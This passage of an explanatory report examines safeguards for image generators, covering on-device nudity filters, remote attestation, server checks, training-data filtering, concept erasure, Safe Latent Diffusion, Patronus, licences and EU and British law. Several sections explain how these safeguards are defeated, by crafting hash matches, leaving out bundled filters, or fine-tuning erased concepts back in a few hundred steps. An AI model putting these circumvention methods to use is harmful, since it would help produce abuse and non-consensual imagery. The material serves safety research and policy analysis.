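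A 96-bit hash has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible values, too many to find a match by trying random pictures. But as with other neural filters, someone with the network's weights can calculate which changes to a picture move its hash towards a chosen value.

Apple responded that the extracted version was not the final one, and that a second hash on its servers would catch false matches before any person saw them. The second hash was a sensible precaution, because it would be hard to craft a picture that matched on both hashes without having seen the one on the servers. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. The extraction added to the criticism, but privacy groups had objected from the start to scanning people's own phones, and feared that governments would demand additions to the list.

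### Phones that block nudity

NeuralHash could only recognise pictures on a list, so it would not have detected newly generated ones. A filter for those has to classify pictures by their content. Apple's Communication Safety, which is on by default for children's accounts, checks pictures for nudity on the device, blurs those it flags and warns the child. Adults can turn on a similar warning.

In 2025 the Finnish phone maker HMD introduced the Fuse, a phone for children. Its software, from the British company SafeToNet, blocks nudity in the camera and on the screen, whichever app it comes from. Unlike a filter bundled with an image generator, it still works if the child switches to another generator. The parent, who controls the phone, also wants the block in place.

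In December 2025, the government said it wanted to make it impossible for children in Britain to take, share or view nude images. It urged technology companies to build such blocks into their devices but did not legally require them to. If phones blocked nudity for everyone by default, adults would have to prove their age to turn the block off. The filter can work offline and keep every picture on the phone, so most of the loss of privacy would come from the age check.

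There is little public evidence on how accurate these filters are, and a phone shows so many pictures that even a low error rate is noticeable. A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless pictures would be good by the standard of the published tests. But a child who sees 200 harmless pictures a day would still have about two of them blocked, and probably more in summer, when friends share beach photos.

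### Secure hardware and remote attestation

A developer who doesn't control the operating system could try to get similar protection from hardware. Some processors have a protected area whose memory even the operating system can't read. The developer could encrypt the generator and the filter together and release the key only to this area, which would decrypt both and always run them in order. An owner who had switched off a Mac's system protections, for example, still couldn't separate the filter from the generator.

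But most home computers have no protected area suited to this. The security chips in phones protect keys and fingerprint data, and have far too little memory for a generator of several gigabytes. Some server processors and graphics cards, sold mostly for data centres, can protect much larger programs, but even these are not safe from an owner who can open the case. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that used inexpensive equipment to extract secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD server processors.

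Hardware protection also doesn't correct the filter's mistakes, and it prevents owners from checking what a program on their computer is doing. Its advantage is that the generator can work offline once it has the key.

Before handing over the key, the developer's server needs proof that it is dealing with a real protected area and an unmodified filter. Remote attestation provides this:

1. The server sends the device a random number.
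2. The device's security hardware computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer.
4. The server verifies the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version.

If the owner has removed the filter, the hash is different and the server keeps the key. The random number stops the owner from reusing a proof that the device made before the change. But an attacker who extracts the signing key, as the TEE.fail researchers did, can forge the proof.

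Attestation also requires the server to have something to withhold. An open-weight generator is already on the owner's disk in usable form, so a failed check has no consequences. Even with an encrypted generator, a check proves only what the device was running at the time. The developer could demand a new proof every day, but the generator would then stop working for anyone who was offline for a week. People who use a modified operating system for harmless reasons could also lose access.

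These proofs can also identify a device, so a server that regularly receives them could build up a record of its owner's activity. Apple's server system, Private Cloud Compute, partly avoids this by using a blind signature to show that a device is allowed to use the service. Apple signs a long-lived token without seeing its contents, so it can later recognise its signature but can't tell which device received it. The device exchanges this token for a batch of one-time tokens, which it uses to make requests.

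Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's servers didn't enforce all of these rules. The servers accepted the same one-time token two to five times and didn't verify the signature on the long-lived token, although Apple's published code includes that check. The researchers also found extra data that could link a device's requests, though Apple limits the risk by giving all the necessary parts only to the server that handles the request.

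Private Cloud Compute also uses attestation, but to protect the user. Apple's server sends the phone proof of which software it is running, and the phone checks this proof before sending any data. Independent researchers can examine the same software to see whether it stores users' requests.

### Moving the check to a server

Cocreator, a feature of Microsoft's Paint program, combines local image generation with server checks. It turns a sketch and a short description into a finished picture. Copilot+ PCs, which have a special chip for AI, generate the picture on the device, but users still need an internet connection and a Microsoft account. Microsoft says its Azure cloud service helps keep the results safe. The company says it collects prompts along with user and device identifiers to prevent abuse, but does not store the pictures.

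A check on Microsoft's servers has the usual advantages of a server filter, and Microsoft can update it for everyone at once. But the generator is still on the user's machine. If it can work without the server's approval, anyone who gets hold of it can skip the request. In that case, Microsoft depends on Windows to protect the generator, much as Apple depends on its own operating system.

The arrangement also gives up two of the main reasons for generating pictures locally: keeping prompts on the computer and working offline. A server that receives only the prompt can't check the generated picture. Sending the picture as well would fix that but reduce privacy further.

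Apple has moved image generation off the device. When Dittmar and colleagues tested macOS 15.4, Apple's software made pictures and custom emoji locally. In Apple's third generation of models, announced in 2026, a model on the company's servers generates and edits images. Apple gives no safety reason for the change, and probably wanted a larger model than a phone can run. But the move also lets Apple block a picture before it reaches the user's device.

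A server can also limit how many requests people make. Dittmar and colleagues could freely change the software on their Mac, but this didn't remove the limits on Apple's servers. A long-lived token allowed about 1,000 requests a day, and a separate limit could suspend it for one to two months after as few as 400 consecutive requests in a day. They had to collect tokens from several devices in their laboratory to complete their tests of Apple's text model.

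Someone who needed thousands of attempts to find a gap in a filter would run into the same limits. Apple would find it harder to recognise what that person was doing, because it has promised to delete each request after answering it and has designed the system to hide who sent it. Apple can count the requests, but it has no history that would show they are all variations on the same forbidden picture.

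## Building the safeguard into the generator

A generator that never learned to draw bicycles needs no bicycle filter, so its owner has nothing to switch off. Developers try to approximate this by choosing the generator's training data, fine-tuning it afterwards, or hiding a check inside a part that the pipeline needs. But the owner still has the weights and can train them further, so the strength of a built-in safeguard depends on how much retraining it takes to undo it. Building in a safeguard also usually reduces some of the generator's ordinary ability.

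### Training without the unwanted pictures

For Stable Diffusion 2.0, which came out in November 2022, Stability AI used an automatic detector from LAION to remove adult pictures from the training data. The model card for version 2.1 in Microsoft's catalogue gives a cut-off of 0.1 for the detector's "unsafe" score and calls this conservative. If the score works as a probability, as its name suggests, the developers threw out pictures that the detector considered almost 90% likely to be harmless. (The figure probably describes version 2.0, because the company loosened the filter for 2.1.)

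Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, explained on Discord that an open model could not include both children and adult content. "So get rid of the kids or get rid of the NSFW," he wrote, as quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. His reasoning relies on generators' ability to combine things they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of penguins and pictures of bicycles can draw a penguin on a bicycle, even if no training picture showed one. Removing only illegal pictures would not have been enough, so the company removed the adult content.

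Many users were angry. Artnet News quotes one who asked, "What happened to being a snapshot of the internet?" Meyer (2022) reports in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that Mostaque's explanation did not prevent accusations of censorship. Some of the anger was about a change that had little to do with the filter. Users could no longer imitate certain artists by name, which Mostaque attributed to a new text encoder.

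Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune adult content back into the model. This was true but an awkward defence of a safeguard, because people with worse intentions could do the same. He also argued that adding material to a model is much easier than removing it, which is a better reason for leaving it out at the start.

The filtered model, version 2.0, still produced nudity. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran the 4,703 prompts of I2P, the collection of supposedly inappropriate prompts, through both versions. A nudity detector found exposed body parts in 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0. The new text encoder may account for some of the difference. Gandikota and colleagues report that training on filtered data took 150,000 hours of graphics card time, or about 17 years on a single card.

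The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reports that it "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", so users had to work harder to get good pictures of them. Version 2.1 followed within weeks with a filter that still removed adult content but had fewer false positives, and the company reported better anatomy and hands. False positives when filtering training data can make the generator worse at drawing people in general, whereas a false positive in a bundled filter blocks only one picture.

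Child-safety organisations have recommended removing pictures of children from training data that contains adult content. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested how well this would work. For ethical and legal reasons, they used pictures of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in for abuse material. They compared more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children in a captioned collection, and the best found 94% of them. In a collection of billions, the 6% it missed would amount to millions of pictures.

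The team then trained generators from scratch on filtered data. Filtering made the stand-in harder to produce, but at most 12 prompts were still enough to get one with high probability. Removing all pictures of people from the training data works better against prompts. Creţu and colleagues describe an earlier generator trained this way, which its developers could not get to draw any people, harmful or harmless. However, few users would want a generator with that limit.

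### Safety fine-tuning in FLUX.2

For FLUX.2 [dev], Black Forest Labs combined data filtering with several rounds of fine-tuning. The company worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, a British non-profit, to remove known abuse pictures from the training data. The fine-tuning covered both text prompts and requests to alter an uploaded picture. Between rounds, outside testers tried to produce abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate pictures, and the company used their findings in the next round.

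Before the release, an outside evaluator tested the final version with about 2,800 prompts and compared it with other open-weight models. Black Forest Labs reports that the model showed "high resilience" and did better than its leading rivals in these categories. The model card doesn't include the evaluator's name or any scores, so readers can't tell how many prompts the model failed on. Even if it passed every prompt, its true failure rate could still be about one in a thousand, which matters for such a widely downloaded model.

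A larger gap is that the card describes tests with prompts and uploaded pictures but none in which someone first retrained the weights, although users have published retrained versions. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models also include no tests of tampering. The only exception they knew of was OpenAI's gpt-oss, a language model. Before releasing it, OpenAI fine-tuned it for harmful purposes to see what others could do with it.

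### Erasing a concept

Concept erasure is a more targeted kind of fine-tuning. Gandikota and colleagues developed a method that needs only the concept's name, such as "bicycle", and no pictures of it.

At each denoising step, the generator predicts the noise in the unfinished picture. It can make this prediction with or without a text, and the difference between the two predictions is what the text contributes. Gandikota and colleagues train the model to reverse that contribution for one concept. Their target for the new prediction is

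ε(x, c, t) ← ε\*(x, t) − η [ε\*(x, c, t) − ε\*(x, t)]

The terms are:

- x is the unfinished picture, and t is the step that the denoising has reached.
- c is the text that names the concept, here "bicycle".
- ε\*(x, t) is the noise that the original model predicts without any text. The original stays frozen and serves as the teacher.
- ε\*(x, c, t) is the noise that the original predicts when the text is "bicycle".
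- The bracket is the difference between them, or what the word "bicycle" adds.
- η sets the strength of the erasure.
- ε(x, c, t) is the prediction of the copy in training, which the fine-tuning moves towards the value on the right.

Suppose that at one point in the picture the original model predicts 0.2 without text and 0.5 with "bicycle", so the word adds 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, and the word now pushes the picture away from bicycles about as strongly as it used to pull towards them. With η = 3, the target is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7.

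The result depends on which weights the developer changes. In Stable Diffusion, text enters through the cross-attention layers. Fine-tuning only these layers mostly affects prompts that name the concept, which suits erasing an artist's style. To erase nudity, Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned the other layers instead, because a generator can produce nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. On the I2P prompts, the detector found exposed body parts in 134 pictures from the erased model, compared with 796 from the original and 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0. The fine-tuning took 1,000 steps, a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a new model.

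Newer methods are faster still. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports erasing 100 celebrity concepts in 4.3 seconds on one data-centre graphics card.

Gandikota and colleagues claimed that people could not circumvent the erasure even with access to the weights, which would have made such a model safe to distribute. Later work contradicts this. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) tests whether a model has lost its knowledge of a concept or merely avoids it. One test gives the model visual context, such as a picture with a missing part to fill in. An erased model might fail to draw a bicycle from the word alone but still complete one from a picture showing only the wheels. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tested erased models with other inputs as well as text, and concluded that current methods break the link between the text and the concept without fully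 erasing the concept. *VisualErase* (2026) similarly explains that most methods change how the model responds to text about the concept without specifying what it should draw instead.

An erased concept can also reappear by chance. Each picture starts from different random noise, and *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) shows that, with the same prompt, the model can pass a test with one starting pattern and fail with others. Suppose bicycles have been erased, but a prompt still produces one for 1 in 20 starting patterns. A test that makes one picture will miss the problem 95% of the time, but a user who makes 20 pictures has a 64% chance of seeing a bicycle.

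### Safe Latent Diffusion

Safe Latent Diffusion uses similar arithmetic but applies it while the picture is being made. The weights stay as they were. At each step, the pipeline asks the generator for three noise predictions: one without text, one for the user's prompt, and one for a written list of unwanted things, which includes violence, nudity and hate. It combines them as

prediction = ε(z) + s [ε(z, p) − ε(z) − γ], where γ = μ [ε(z, S) − ε(z)]

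Here z is the unfinished picture, p the prompt and S the list of unwanted things. The number s controls how closely the picture follows the prompt. Without γ, this is the normal way to generate a picture from text. The term γ moves the picture away from the things in S, and μ limits this to the parts of the prediction where the prompt is moving the picture towards one of them. For most harmless prompts, μ should be zero almost everywhere, which leaves the picture largely unchanged.

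Two classifiers together flagged 39% of the pictures Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from the I2P prompts as inappropriate. Safe Latent Diffusion reduced this to 29% at the weakest of its four settings and 9% at the strongest. The researchers believe most of the remaining 9% were false positives. The settings also differ in how much they change a picture. In one example, the medium setting put a nude figure in a bikini, while the two strongest produced something more like a dress.

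Safe Latent Diffusion also reduces nudity that users never asked for. When the researchers combined the names of 50 countries with a neutral word for the human body, Stable Diffusion produced nude pictures 35% of the time on average, but over 75% of the time for Japan. With the method's second-strongest setting, the average fell to about 9% and the rate for Japan to 12%.

Safe Latent Diffusion consists entirely of pipeline code, so an owner can leave it out as easily as a bundled filter. Loading the same weights into an ordinary pipeline gives ordinary Stable Diffusion. The method suits people who want its protection and companies that run the generator on their own servers. Researchers are still improving this approach. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), for example, also steers generation without retraining the model.

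*Safe Latent Diffusion* advises developers not to remove all inappropriate material from the training data, because its method relies on the generator having learned what to avoid. That advice makes sense for a hosted model, but an open-weight developer who follows it gives every owner a model that has learned this material. The method can also be combined with data filtering. It produced even fewer inappropriate images with Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, than with version 1.4.

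### Patronus and the check inside the decoder

An output filter is easy to leave out because the pipeline works without it. *PATRONUS* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025) puts the check inside the decoder, which the pipeline needs to turn latents into pixels.

Li and colleagues fine-tune the decoder to reproduce harmless pictures from their latents as before, but to output values close to zero, which form a black image, when the latents encode unwanted content. If bicycles were the unwanted content, the decoder would draw a harbour wall normally but return an almost black image if a bicycle were leaning against it. The decoder receives only the latents, so unusual wording in the prompt doesn't directly affect it. They also fine-tune the U-Net, the part of the generator that predicts the noise, to handle unwanted content badly.

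An owner could still try to retrain either part. To make this harder, Li and colleagues simulate such an attempt during their own training:

1. They make a copy of the protected part and fine-tune it on unwanted pictures, as an attacker would.
2. They measure how well the copy now reproduces such pictures.
3. They adjust the original so that the same attack would have worked less well.
4. They repeat this many times with different versions of the attack, while also training on harmless pictures so that the generator stays useful.

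The aim is to find weights that are hard to fine-tune towards the unwanted content, whereas developers normally want a model that learns new subjects quickly.

Patronus worked well against people who only write prompts. Four human judges found that the unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced at least one unsafe picture in five attempts for 40% of 931 sexual prompts from I2P. With Patronus, the rate was 3%. For prompts from one automated attack, the rate fell from 85% to 1%. Harmless pictures scored about the same as before on standard measures of image quality, and only 1% of harmless prompts triggered the defence.

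Li and colleagues also fine-tuned protected models on 200 unsafe pictures with captions. They used a CLIP score to track how closely the pictures matched their prompts. A plain black image scores about 15. Gandikota and colleagues' method lost its protection after about two steps, scoring 32.5, and SafeGen, another erasure method, lost its protection after about ten, scoring 34.2. Patronus stayed near 17.5. It occasionally produced unsafe pictures, but only when the attacker used more than about 2,000 pictures and 500 steps. By Li and colleagues' estimate, that is ten times the data and 25 times the computing that the older methods could withstand.

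The comparison may be slightly unfair to Gandikota and colleagues. Li and colleagues say their version of the older method changes the cross-attention layers, but Gandikota and colleagues recommended changing the other layers for nudity. The recommended version might have lasted longer, though there is no evidence that it would have lasted close to 500 steps.

Even 500 steps is not a long training run, since Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 to erase a concept. Li and colleagues accept that nobody can stop an attacker with unlimited data and computing power, who could train a new generator from scratch. They aim to make an attack require more of both. A realistic attacker's resources lie somewhere between Li and colleagues' limit and unlimited.

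The tests leave out several attackers:

- Nobody attacked the decoder and the U-Net together. Each test assumed that the attacker had already defeated one of them and measured how well the other held.
- The comparison of different training methods for attacking the decoder stopped after 50 steps. The most successful was still improving quickly. Its error on unwanted pictures fell from 0.032 to 0.019 in the last ten steps, compared with about 0.003 for an unprotected decoder.
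- Two of the training methods brought the U-Net's error close to that of the original model. Li and colleagues count this as a successful defence because the error stayed slightly higher.
- All the tests used Stable Diffusion, so it is unclear whether the method works on newer and much larger generators such as FLUX.2.

Patronus also cannot protect a generator that has already been released without it. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 has been public since 2022, so anyone who dislikes the protected version can use that one.

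### How quickly retraining brings content back

Creţu and colleagues offer a useful way to compare these safeguards, which is to estimate how long someone needs to get an unwanted picture:

time = t₁ + t₂ × Q

Here t₁ is the time spent retraining the model (zero for someone who only writes prompts), t₂ is the time to make and check one picture, and Q is the number of attempts needed for a good chance of success.

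Suppose a safeguard lowers the share of pictures with a bicycle from one in five to one in 50. To have a 95% chance of getting at least one picture with a bicycle, a user needs 149 attempts instead of 14. At ten seconds a picture, that takes about 25 minutes instead of a little over two, which is a minor nuisance on a home computer.

For an open-weight model, t₁ matters more. Creţu and colleagues argue that a good safeguard should make retraining take about as much effort as training a new model. With current methods, retraining takes less than an hour on hardware anyone can rent cheaply.

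A generator can learn a missing concept quickly because it has already learned nearly everything the concept requires. A model trained without pictures of bicycles has still learned to draw wheels, metal tubes, leather seats and people sitting on horses, and how light falls on all of them. It only has to learn how the parts fit together. A model whose concept was erased may need even less training, if the erasure mostly cut the link between the word and a shape the model can still draw.

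The experiments fit this explanation. After Creţu and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered generators on 1,000 pictures of the kind that had been removed, they needed about as many prompts to get the stand-in as they did with the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning worked even on a generator whose training data they had filtered perfectly. They conclude that current filtering offers limited protection for hosted models and none for open-weight ones. Their generators were small by current standards, but a larger model usually learns a new subject at least as easily.

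*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reversed several leading erasure methods through further training. It proposes a replacement that resisted the same attack better in the paper's own tests.

Such tests tend to favour the defence, because its developers choose the attacker. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (2026) examines this problem for four methods that, like Patronus, prepare a model in advance against harmful fine-tuning. In one example, the protected model resisted learning Van Gogh's style when the attacker trained it in the way the defence had simulated, but attackers who used settings the defence had not anticipated could often succeed. Patronus was not among the four methods. Li and colleagues did test it against some training methods they had not simulated, which is a point in its favour, but they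 still chose the tests themselves.

Researchers have found much the same with language models. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight language models, some with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Most of the defences that developers had added during safety training failed. There was also no simple rule for which models resisted better. The difference between safety-trained and raw versions went in opposite directions in the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. According to the paper, researchers' claims about their defences had been hard to compare because they used different attacks and measures.

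A tenfold increase in the resources an attacker needs has limited value because one person can retrain the model and share the result, as with a removed filter. A built-in safeguard works better against people who take the official version and never look for another. They don't have to do anything for it to work, and a programmer can't accidentally leave it out when moving the model to a new library.

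### What harmless users lose

Removing one subject from a generator usually damages others. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten easily recognised objects, one at a time, and measured how often a classifier could recognise each object in the generator's pictures. On average, the rate fell from 78.2% to 12.6% for the erased object and from 78.2% to 63.2% for the other nine. Erasing the French horn worked almost perfectly but did the most damage, reducing the rate for the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Churches were the hardest to erase, as the generator often left out the cross but drew the rest of the building.

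Stronger erasure does more damage to unrelated concepts. For nudity, η = 1 removed 83% of cases and lowered the recognition of ordinary objects by 7%. Raising η to 10 removed 92% of cases but lowered recognition by 34%. Removing the last nine percentage points therefore lowered recognition nearly four times as much as removing the first 83. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* found the same trade-off among other methods, where more thorough erasure did more harm to unrelated concepts.

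Related objects make erasure harder to target. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) tried to remove couches and teddy bears along with their variants, such as couches of a particular colour. When all the variants were erased at once, the models still drew things that looked like couches and bears. Erasing them one after another worked better, though with two of the methods the models still drew couches. The study did not cover methods based on fine-tuning, which may have other side effects. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned for safety produce worse pictures of harmless subjects and follow prompts less closely, and proposes changing fewer weights to limit the damage.

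Data filtering has less predictable effects. The generators that Creţu and colleagues trained without most pictures of children had trouble drawing a playground, presumably because most photographs of playgrounds have children in them. When prompted for a woman or a mother, they were also less likely to draw a young one. A developer might not think to test for either of these side effects.

Safe Latent Diffusion did little harm to image quality by comparison. Its score on a standard quality measure worsened from 14.43 to 18.76 at the strongest setting (lower is better), but about 60% or more of the people in a user study rated its pictures as good as or better than the originals. Users can choose the strength. An artist might want the weakest setting, which the researchers say may still allow nudity in oil paintings, while a parent could choose the strongest.

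A medical illustrator who can't work with a bundled filter can leave it out and get the generator's full ability back. Users can't do this when the safeguard is in the weights. If the generator never learned anatomy properly, the illustrator has to collect suitable pictures and fine-tune the model, which is also what someone with harmful intentions would do. If the developer has made the model resist harmful fine-tuning, it may resist the illustrator's too.

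## Licences, hosting platforms and law

Developers, websites and lawmakers have written rules for image generators whose filters they cannot lock. An illustrator drawing an anatomy plate and someone making a fake nude of a classmate can both leave out the filter in the same way, but a contract or law can distinguish between them by their purpose and what they do with the picture.

### What the licences require

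The licence for FLUX.2 [dev] requires filters or manual review, but its full terms are looser for some people and stricter for others.

Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers the company's [dev] models, gives users two options. They can run a filter against "unlawful or infringing content", either the company's or another, or they can have output reviewed for such content before they distribute or display it. Neither option mentions nudity. A painter who generates lawful nudes at home and looks through them before sending any to a friend seems to comply without running a filter. A web app that shows visitors their pictures before anyone has reviewed them needs one.

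A separate clause could limit this freedom by forbidding users to remove "any security or protection" that the company uses with the model, or to enable functions that the model disables. Read strictly, the clause could stop a developer from replacing the supplied filter with a better one, although the first clause plainly allows other filters. It could also forbid fine-tuning that restores a suppressed concept. The licence permits non-commercial research, but this clause has no exception for people who test safeguards.

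Anyone who shares a modified copy has to pass on the licence and state that they changed the model, but the conditions for sharing don't require them to include the filter. A user can therefore receive a quantized copy without a filter and still have a duty to filter or review.

NVIDIA has changed its rule on filters at least twice. The June 2024 version of its Open Model License has no clause about guardrails. Under the April 2025 version, users who bypass or disable a guardrail, or reduce its efficacy, automatically lose their rights to the model. The clause also covers a guardrail's "hyperparameter", meaning a setting such as a threshold. Under a literal reading, a developer who slightly raised the threshold of a bicycle filter so that it stopped blocking wheelchairs would have lost the licence.

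NVIDIA (2025) relaxed the clause that October. Users now keep their rights if they put in a "substantially similar" guardrail that suits their use. This helps a developer who wants to swap the filter for one with fewer false positives. It may not help a film student who wants two actors' faces left unblurred, or a researcher who needs unfiltered output, because having no guardrail is hard to describe as having a similar one. The agreement doesn't define "substantially similar", so NVIDIA and its users could disagree about whether a given replacement qualifies.

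### Whom a licence can reach

When a breach ends a licence, the weights keep working on the user's computer. To enforce the licence, the developer has to learn about the breach, find out who is responsible, and decide whether a lawsuit is worth the money.

Enforcing a filter requirement is realistic against a company with a public app, which has an address and customers. Black Forest Labs writes that it may approach known deployers of FLUX.2 [dev] at random to verify that they use filters or manual review. Businesses also have a financial reason to comply, because the licence requires users to cover the developer's losses and legal fees from claims connected with their use of the model, including their failure to filter where the licence requires it.

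A random check would achieve much less against a private user. Someone at home could reply that they review every picture before sharing it, and the company would have no way to verify this. People who got their copy from a third party may not be on any list of known users.

The legal basis for a claim is also uncertain. In a 2008 case about model railway software, a US federal appeals court held that breaking the licence conditions on freely shared software can infringe copyright. But people wrote that software, whereas a training program calculates a model's weights, and it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, the licence may work only as a contract, and someone who got the weights from a stranger could argue that they never agreed to it.

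Black Forest Labs reports that it sends takedown requests to websites, services and businesses that misuse its models, but it doesn't say how many. Its *Responsible AI Development Policy* promises to monitor patterns of use after release but doesn't explain how the company would do this for a model that runs offline.

### What hosting platforms can do

A website that hosts models is easier to find than the people who download them, and it can act both before and after a download.

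Visitors to the official FLUX.2 [dev] page must log in, agree to share their contact information, and accept the licence before they can open the files. This gate gives the developer evidence that users accepted the terms and some way to contact them. It doesn't check what users do with the files afterwards, and it doesn't apply to copies hosted on ungated pages.

A platform can also remove a model, but people may upload it elsewhere, as they did on Hugging Face after Civitai's ban. A host could use hashes to block files it has already removed, but a quantized copy contains different numbers and so has a different hash. To catch such a copy, the host would have to compare the models' behaviour or rely on reports.

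Search engines can still list a site's pages after the site goes offline. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched for the names of members of the European Parliament on websites known for sexual deepfakes. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages from domains that had gone offline, for example because authorities had seized them. The researchers want search engines to automatically drop all results for seized domains.

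Hugging Face could in principle filter every picture that its Spaces produce, whatever each Space's author had decided. This looks like the most useful step a host could take, since hardly any Spaces in the AI Forensics audit showed a filter of their own. But the platform would have to choose one filter for medical tools, art projects and children's storybooks, and its false positives would affect all of them. It could let authors apply for looser settings, but it would need staff to review the applications. The filter would not affect models that people have downloaded.

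*EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) explains that the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms of every size to remove illegal content once they know about it, but not to monitor everything their users upload. Only very large platforms and search engines must also assess and reduce the wider risks of their services. The act applies to a picture once someone shares it on a platform, but not while it stays on a home computer. It is less clear how the act treats model files, but a system that nobody may lawfully offer in the EU could well count as illegal content.

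### The EU ban

An EU-wide ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate pictures of people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Lawmakers added it to the AI Act of 2024 after people used the picture-editing feature of the chatbot Grok to make large numbers of sexualised deepfakes on X. The penalty can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

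The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official wording, which covers realistic images, video and audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity, unless that person has explicitly consented. The rules for providers, who put a system on the market or into service, differ from those for deployers, who use one.

A provider breaks the law by offering a system intended to make the banned material. If the system has another purpose, the provider breaks the law only when two conditions are both met:

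1. The banned material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system, and getting it doesn't require "significant technical modification".
2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the material reliably and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

If the law banned pictures of bicycles, a generator that draws them on request would meet the first condition. If it ran on a server behind a good filter, it wouldn't meet the second, so it would stay legal. The case is harder when the same generator runs on the user's own machine, with a good filter that the user can disable.

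Much then depends on whether leaving out a filter is a "significant technical modification", a phrase the amendment doesn't define. Someone who copies the official Diffusers example for FLUX.2 [dev] gets no filter and has modified nothing. Changing one setting would hardly be significant either. Retraining the weights probably would be, since it changes the generator itself, but it often takes little time or money. Developers will therefore get little credit for many trained-in safeguards if courts measure significance by effort. If courts look instead at how much of the system has changed, developers could get credit even for a safeguard that someone can undo in an afternoon.

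The law's recitals explain its aims. They aren't binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists filters among the possible safeguards, along with cleaning the training data and training a model to refuse. Under the recitals, safeguards should also account for foreseeable circumvention that needs no significant modification. A developer who relies entirely on a bundled filter would struggle to argue that its removal was unforeseeable. Black Forest Labs has a better case because it also filtered its training data and fine-tuned the model.

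The article requires measures that "reliably prevent" the material, but recital 12 is more lenient and accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A safeguard like Patronus, which made unsafe pictures much rarer without ruling them out, might meet the recital's standard but not the article's.

Providers must also respond to misuse after release. The operator of a hosted model can change its filter the same day. For other systems, such as open-source releases, the recitals require only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer distributes the system. The developer of an open-weight model could publish a better version and ask websites to remove the old one, but couldn't recall the copies on people's computers.

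A developer might also argue that a file of weights is not an "AI system". The AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which includes further parts such as a user interface. On this reading, whoever turns the weights into an app is the provider. The argument is weaker for a developer who publishes a complete pipeline with the weights. An open-source licence would not avoid the ban, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source systems doesn't cover prohibited practices.

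### Private users and testers in the EU

The ban on use applies only to deployers who use a system in order to make the banned material. According to the recitals, this includes a deployer who gets around a safeguard to do so. The ban does not cover lawful uses of a system with poor safeguards, or pictures made by accident. The medical illustrator can therefore leave out the filter without breaking this law.

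The AI Act's definition of a deployer, however, excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional activity, so the ban on use doesn't seem to cover private users at home, and other laws have to. Child sexual abuse material is already illegal throughout the EU. For pictures of adults, Seck and Maier point to a directive on violence against women that takes effect in 2027 and will require every EU country to criminalise producing or altering such material and then making it accessible to the public. Someone who makes a picture of an adult neighbour and never shows it to anyone may fall outside both the ban and the directive, though some countries' own laws could still apply.

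The recitals allow red-teaming, which here means deliberately trying to make a system produce child sexual abuse material to check whether it complies with the ban on such material. But this exception depends on defences in each country's criminal law, so a test that is lawful in one EU country may be a crime in another.

### Early enforcement

National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement of the ban, and people can complain to them or go directly to court. The Brussels Times reports that on the ban's first day, the Commission used the Digital Services Act to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about undressing apps on their services. The Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The final version may clarify what counts as a significant modification.

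Authorities are behind in enforcing the EU ban on sexualized deepfakes. On the day it took effect, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a count by the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* cites the count, relaying a report by Politico. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the regulators that the AI Act requires, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary.

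One day is too short to judge a law, but these websites should be the easiest cases because their purpose is obvious. In a case against the developer of a general image model, authorities would also have to investigate the model's safeguards and argue what users can foreseeably do to them. In June, Soares (2026) reported in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers to enforce the ban. An official at Luxembourg's data protection authority told her that the ban was "not a strict prohibition", since it depends on a system's purpose and use.

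### British offences

According to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026), Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 became law on 29 April, and its new offences cover both individuals and companies. These offences target the tools and their makers.

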